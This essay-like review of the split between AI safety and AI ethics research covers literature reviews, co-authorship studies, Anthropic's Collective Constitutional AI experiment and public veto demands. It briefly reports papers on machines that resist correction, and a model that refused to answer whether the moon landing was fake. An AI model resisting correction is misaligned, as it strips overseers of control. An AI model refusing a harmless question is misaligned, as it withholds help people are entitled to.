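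The largest of the eight groups of papers dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs. The next groups, in descending order of size, covered lack of monitoring, badly specified systems, lack of control over what a system does, unsafe exploration, deliberate attacks, and changing conditions. The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, included work on machines that resist correction and the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety extends older work on the safety of technology, and that presenting it as a project about extinction drives away people who could contribute.

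Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's numbers are good evidence about peer-reviewed papers that use their search terms, but weaker evidence about the movement the critics had in mind. The search term "robust" brings in much ordinary work on classifying noisy data, which helped produce the largest group. As they acknowledge, the review also leaves out most preprints and all posts on forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. It also sorts papers by topic, and someone who studies how to make an agent follow human preferences may be doing so out of concern about extinction without mentioning it.

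The review undermines the critics' charge that safety researchers as a whole neglect present systems, since most of the papers it covers are about current machine learning. But it supports their charge that these researchers define safety technically, because the largest group of methods is new algorithms, and safety in the wider setting of use is only a minor topic. Leveson would also reject part of the claimed link with older engineering. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compare research on accuracy and noise to reliability engineering and count it as part of the safety tradition, whereas she treats reliability and safety as separate.

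### Two literatures that seldom meet

Later studies have measured how little the two communities work together. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people from the same camp. Only 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the camps. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within one camp rose to 90.7%.

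The division looks less sharp in another of their figures. They labelled authors by the keywords in their papers, and 51% of those with two or more papers had used terms from both lists. Many researchers write about both sets of topics, even if they seldom co-write with people from the other side.

After their 2025 review, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh asked whether papers from one field discuss the other at all. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), they collected 1,775 papers from FAccT and its sister conference AIES and 1,780 on AI safety, this time including preprints. They had a language model score each paper on how much it engages with the other field and how much it combines the two.

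| Relation to the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| Disengagement | 95.4% of the total |
| Coexistence: acknowledges the other field but keeps to its own agenda | 72 |
| Critical bridging: works on shared problems and states disagreements | 59 |
| Radical confrontation: tries to discredit the other field | 32 |

"Disengagement" sounds more hostile than what the scores measure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper could receive the label just for not mentioning the other field, and a study of noisy images has little reason to mention it. Fewer than one paper in a hundred was confrontational, so the public quarrel of 2023 was not typical of what either community publishes. Ethics papers were more likely than safety papers to be confrontational and less likely to build bridges.

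A Stanford workshop in November 2023 brought safety researchers together with researchers on fairness and accountability to discuss their work (Stanford HAI, 2024). In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) acknowledge past conflict between the groups but find that their aims overlap considerably. Their agenda treats AI systems as parts of larger systems of people and technology, which is close to Dobbe's starting point. Its authors include Krueger and the Future of Life Institute's Victoria Krakovna.

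### Letting the public write a model's rules

The most concrete attempt to share authority over a model came from Anthropic, an AI developer. In its Constitutional AI method, developers write a list of principles, the "constitution", and train the model to prefer answers that fit them. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, let members of the public supply the principles. They presented the results at FAccT in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

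The researchers recruited a sample of 1,002 US adults that matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match it by race because the survey company did not track it, and they excluded anyone who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used a modified version of Polis, an online tool for finding agreement in large groups, and had to vote on at least 30 statements about how a chatbot should behave before adding any of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 statements.

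A simple majority could have let one large group overrule a smaller one, so Huang and colleagues used a stricter rule. Software sorted the participants by their votes into two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement then received a score:

score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B.

They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, matching the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cutoff score at 0.723.

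| Agreement in the larger group | Agreement in the smaller group | Agreement overall | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 86% | 0.72 | just misses the cutoff |
| 95% | 40% | 76% | 0.38 | left out |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | kept |

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises the method as more democratic but objects that it is a kind of majority rule. The second row partly answers this objection, because the smaller group can block the statement even though three quarters of all participants agree. Part of the objection remains in the third row, where one person in twenty disagrees. These people are spread evenly across both groups, so their disagreement has no effect under the rule. The migrants and content moderators whom Gebru and her co-authors named would probably be such a scattered minority, and a representative sample gives them no more weight than anyone else.

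About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, for example to people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, which makes it unusually easy to attribute differences between the models to the constitutions.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
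|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a gap of 22 points means that raters would prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time. This small difference favours Anthropic's constitution and is only just statistically significant. The public's model showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a test of whether models rely on stereotypes when a question leaves out the facts needed to answer it. The improvement was relatively large for disability. But the nine results come from a single pair of models, and Huang and colleagues note that other researchers have criticised tests of this kind.

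The public's model also expressed opinions that were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum than the other model's. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to take sides, as its principles on impartiality encouraged. It more often answered when there was clear evidence. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained why scientists believe the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

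None of these tests measures whether the model follows its constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges this, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that no one had yet studied how closely such a model follows any specific principle. Without that measurement, the members of the public who wrote the rules cannot check whether the model follows them.

### The power to refuse

Critics of AI safety had asked for a say in whether systems should be built or used at all. Dobbe and colleagues wanted the option of not building a system, FAccT's signatories wrote of resisting some systems, and the ACLU called for a moratorium on police use of face recognition. But in Collective Constitutional AI, every principle had to fit the template "Choose the response that...", so participants could influence only how the model answers. The researchers removed the suggestion that the AI should report illegal activity,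 because changing its constitution could not make it do so. They would presumably also have removed a demand that Anthropic not sell the model to the police.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover the public's role in organisational or governance decisions, and that it could do harm by distracting from that role. In the terms of the hard choices framework, the public helped to set the criteria for judging a model that the company had already decided to build, but had no vote on the model's purpose or its customers. When two principles conflict, the method leaves the trade-off to the model, although this is where a value decision is most needed. The principles are also not safety constraints in Leveson's sense, since they shape what a model tends to write and nobody outside the model enforces them.

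The vote also happened only once. In its account of the Stanford workshop, the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society asks how people could keep contesting a model's rules, as citizens contest a national constitution through lawsuits and civil disobedience. It adds that community advocacy groups are missing from much work on AI safety. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) tries to combine the public's wishes with expert knowledge in setting a model's rules, but it too addresses how a model should behave, not whether a company should build it.

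The broadest demand that the public be able to refuse a technology has since come from the other side of the 2023 dispute. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". It has 134,015 signatures. The ban would give the public a veto over a whole technology, which is more than anyone offered the people in Amazon's face-recognition searches or the families in the Dutch benefits scandal. However, the brief statement does not specify which public would have to agree, how it would be consulted, or how much agreement would be enough. Huang and colleagues had to answer all of these questions before training a chatbot, and they describe several of their answers as subjective.
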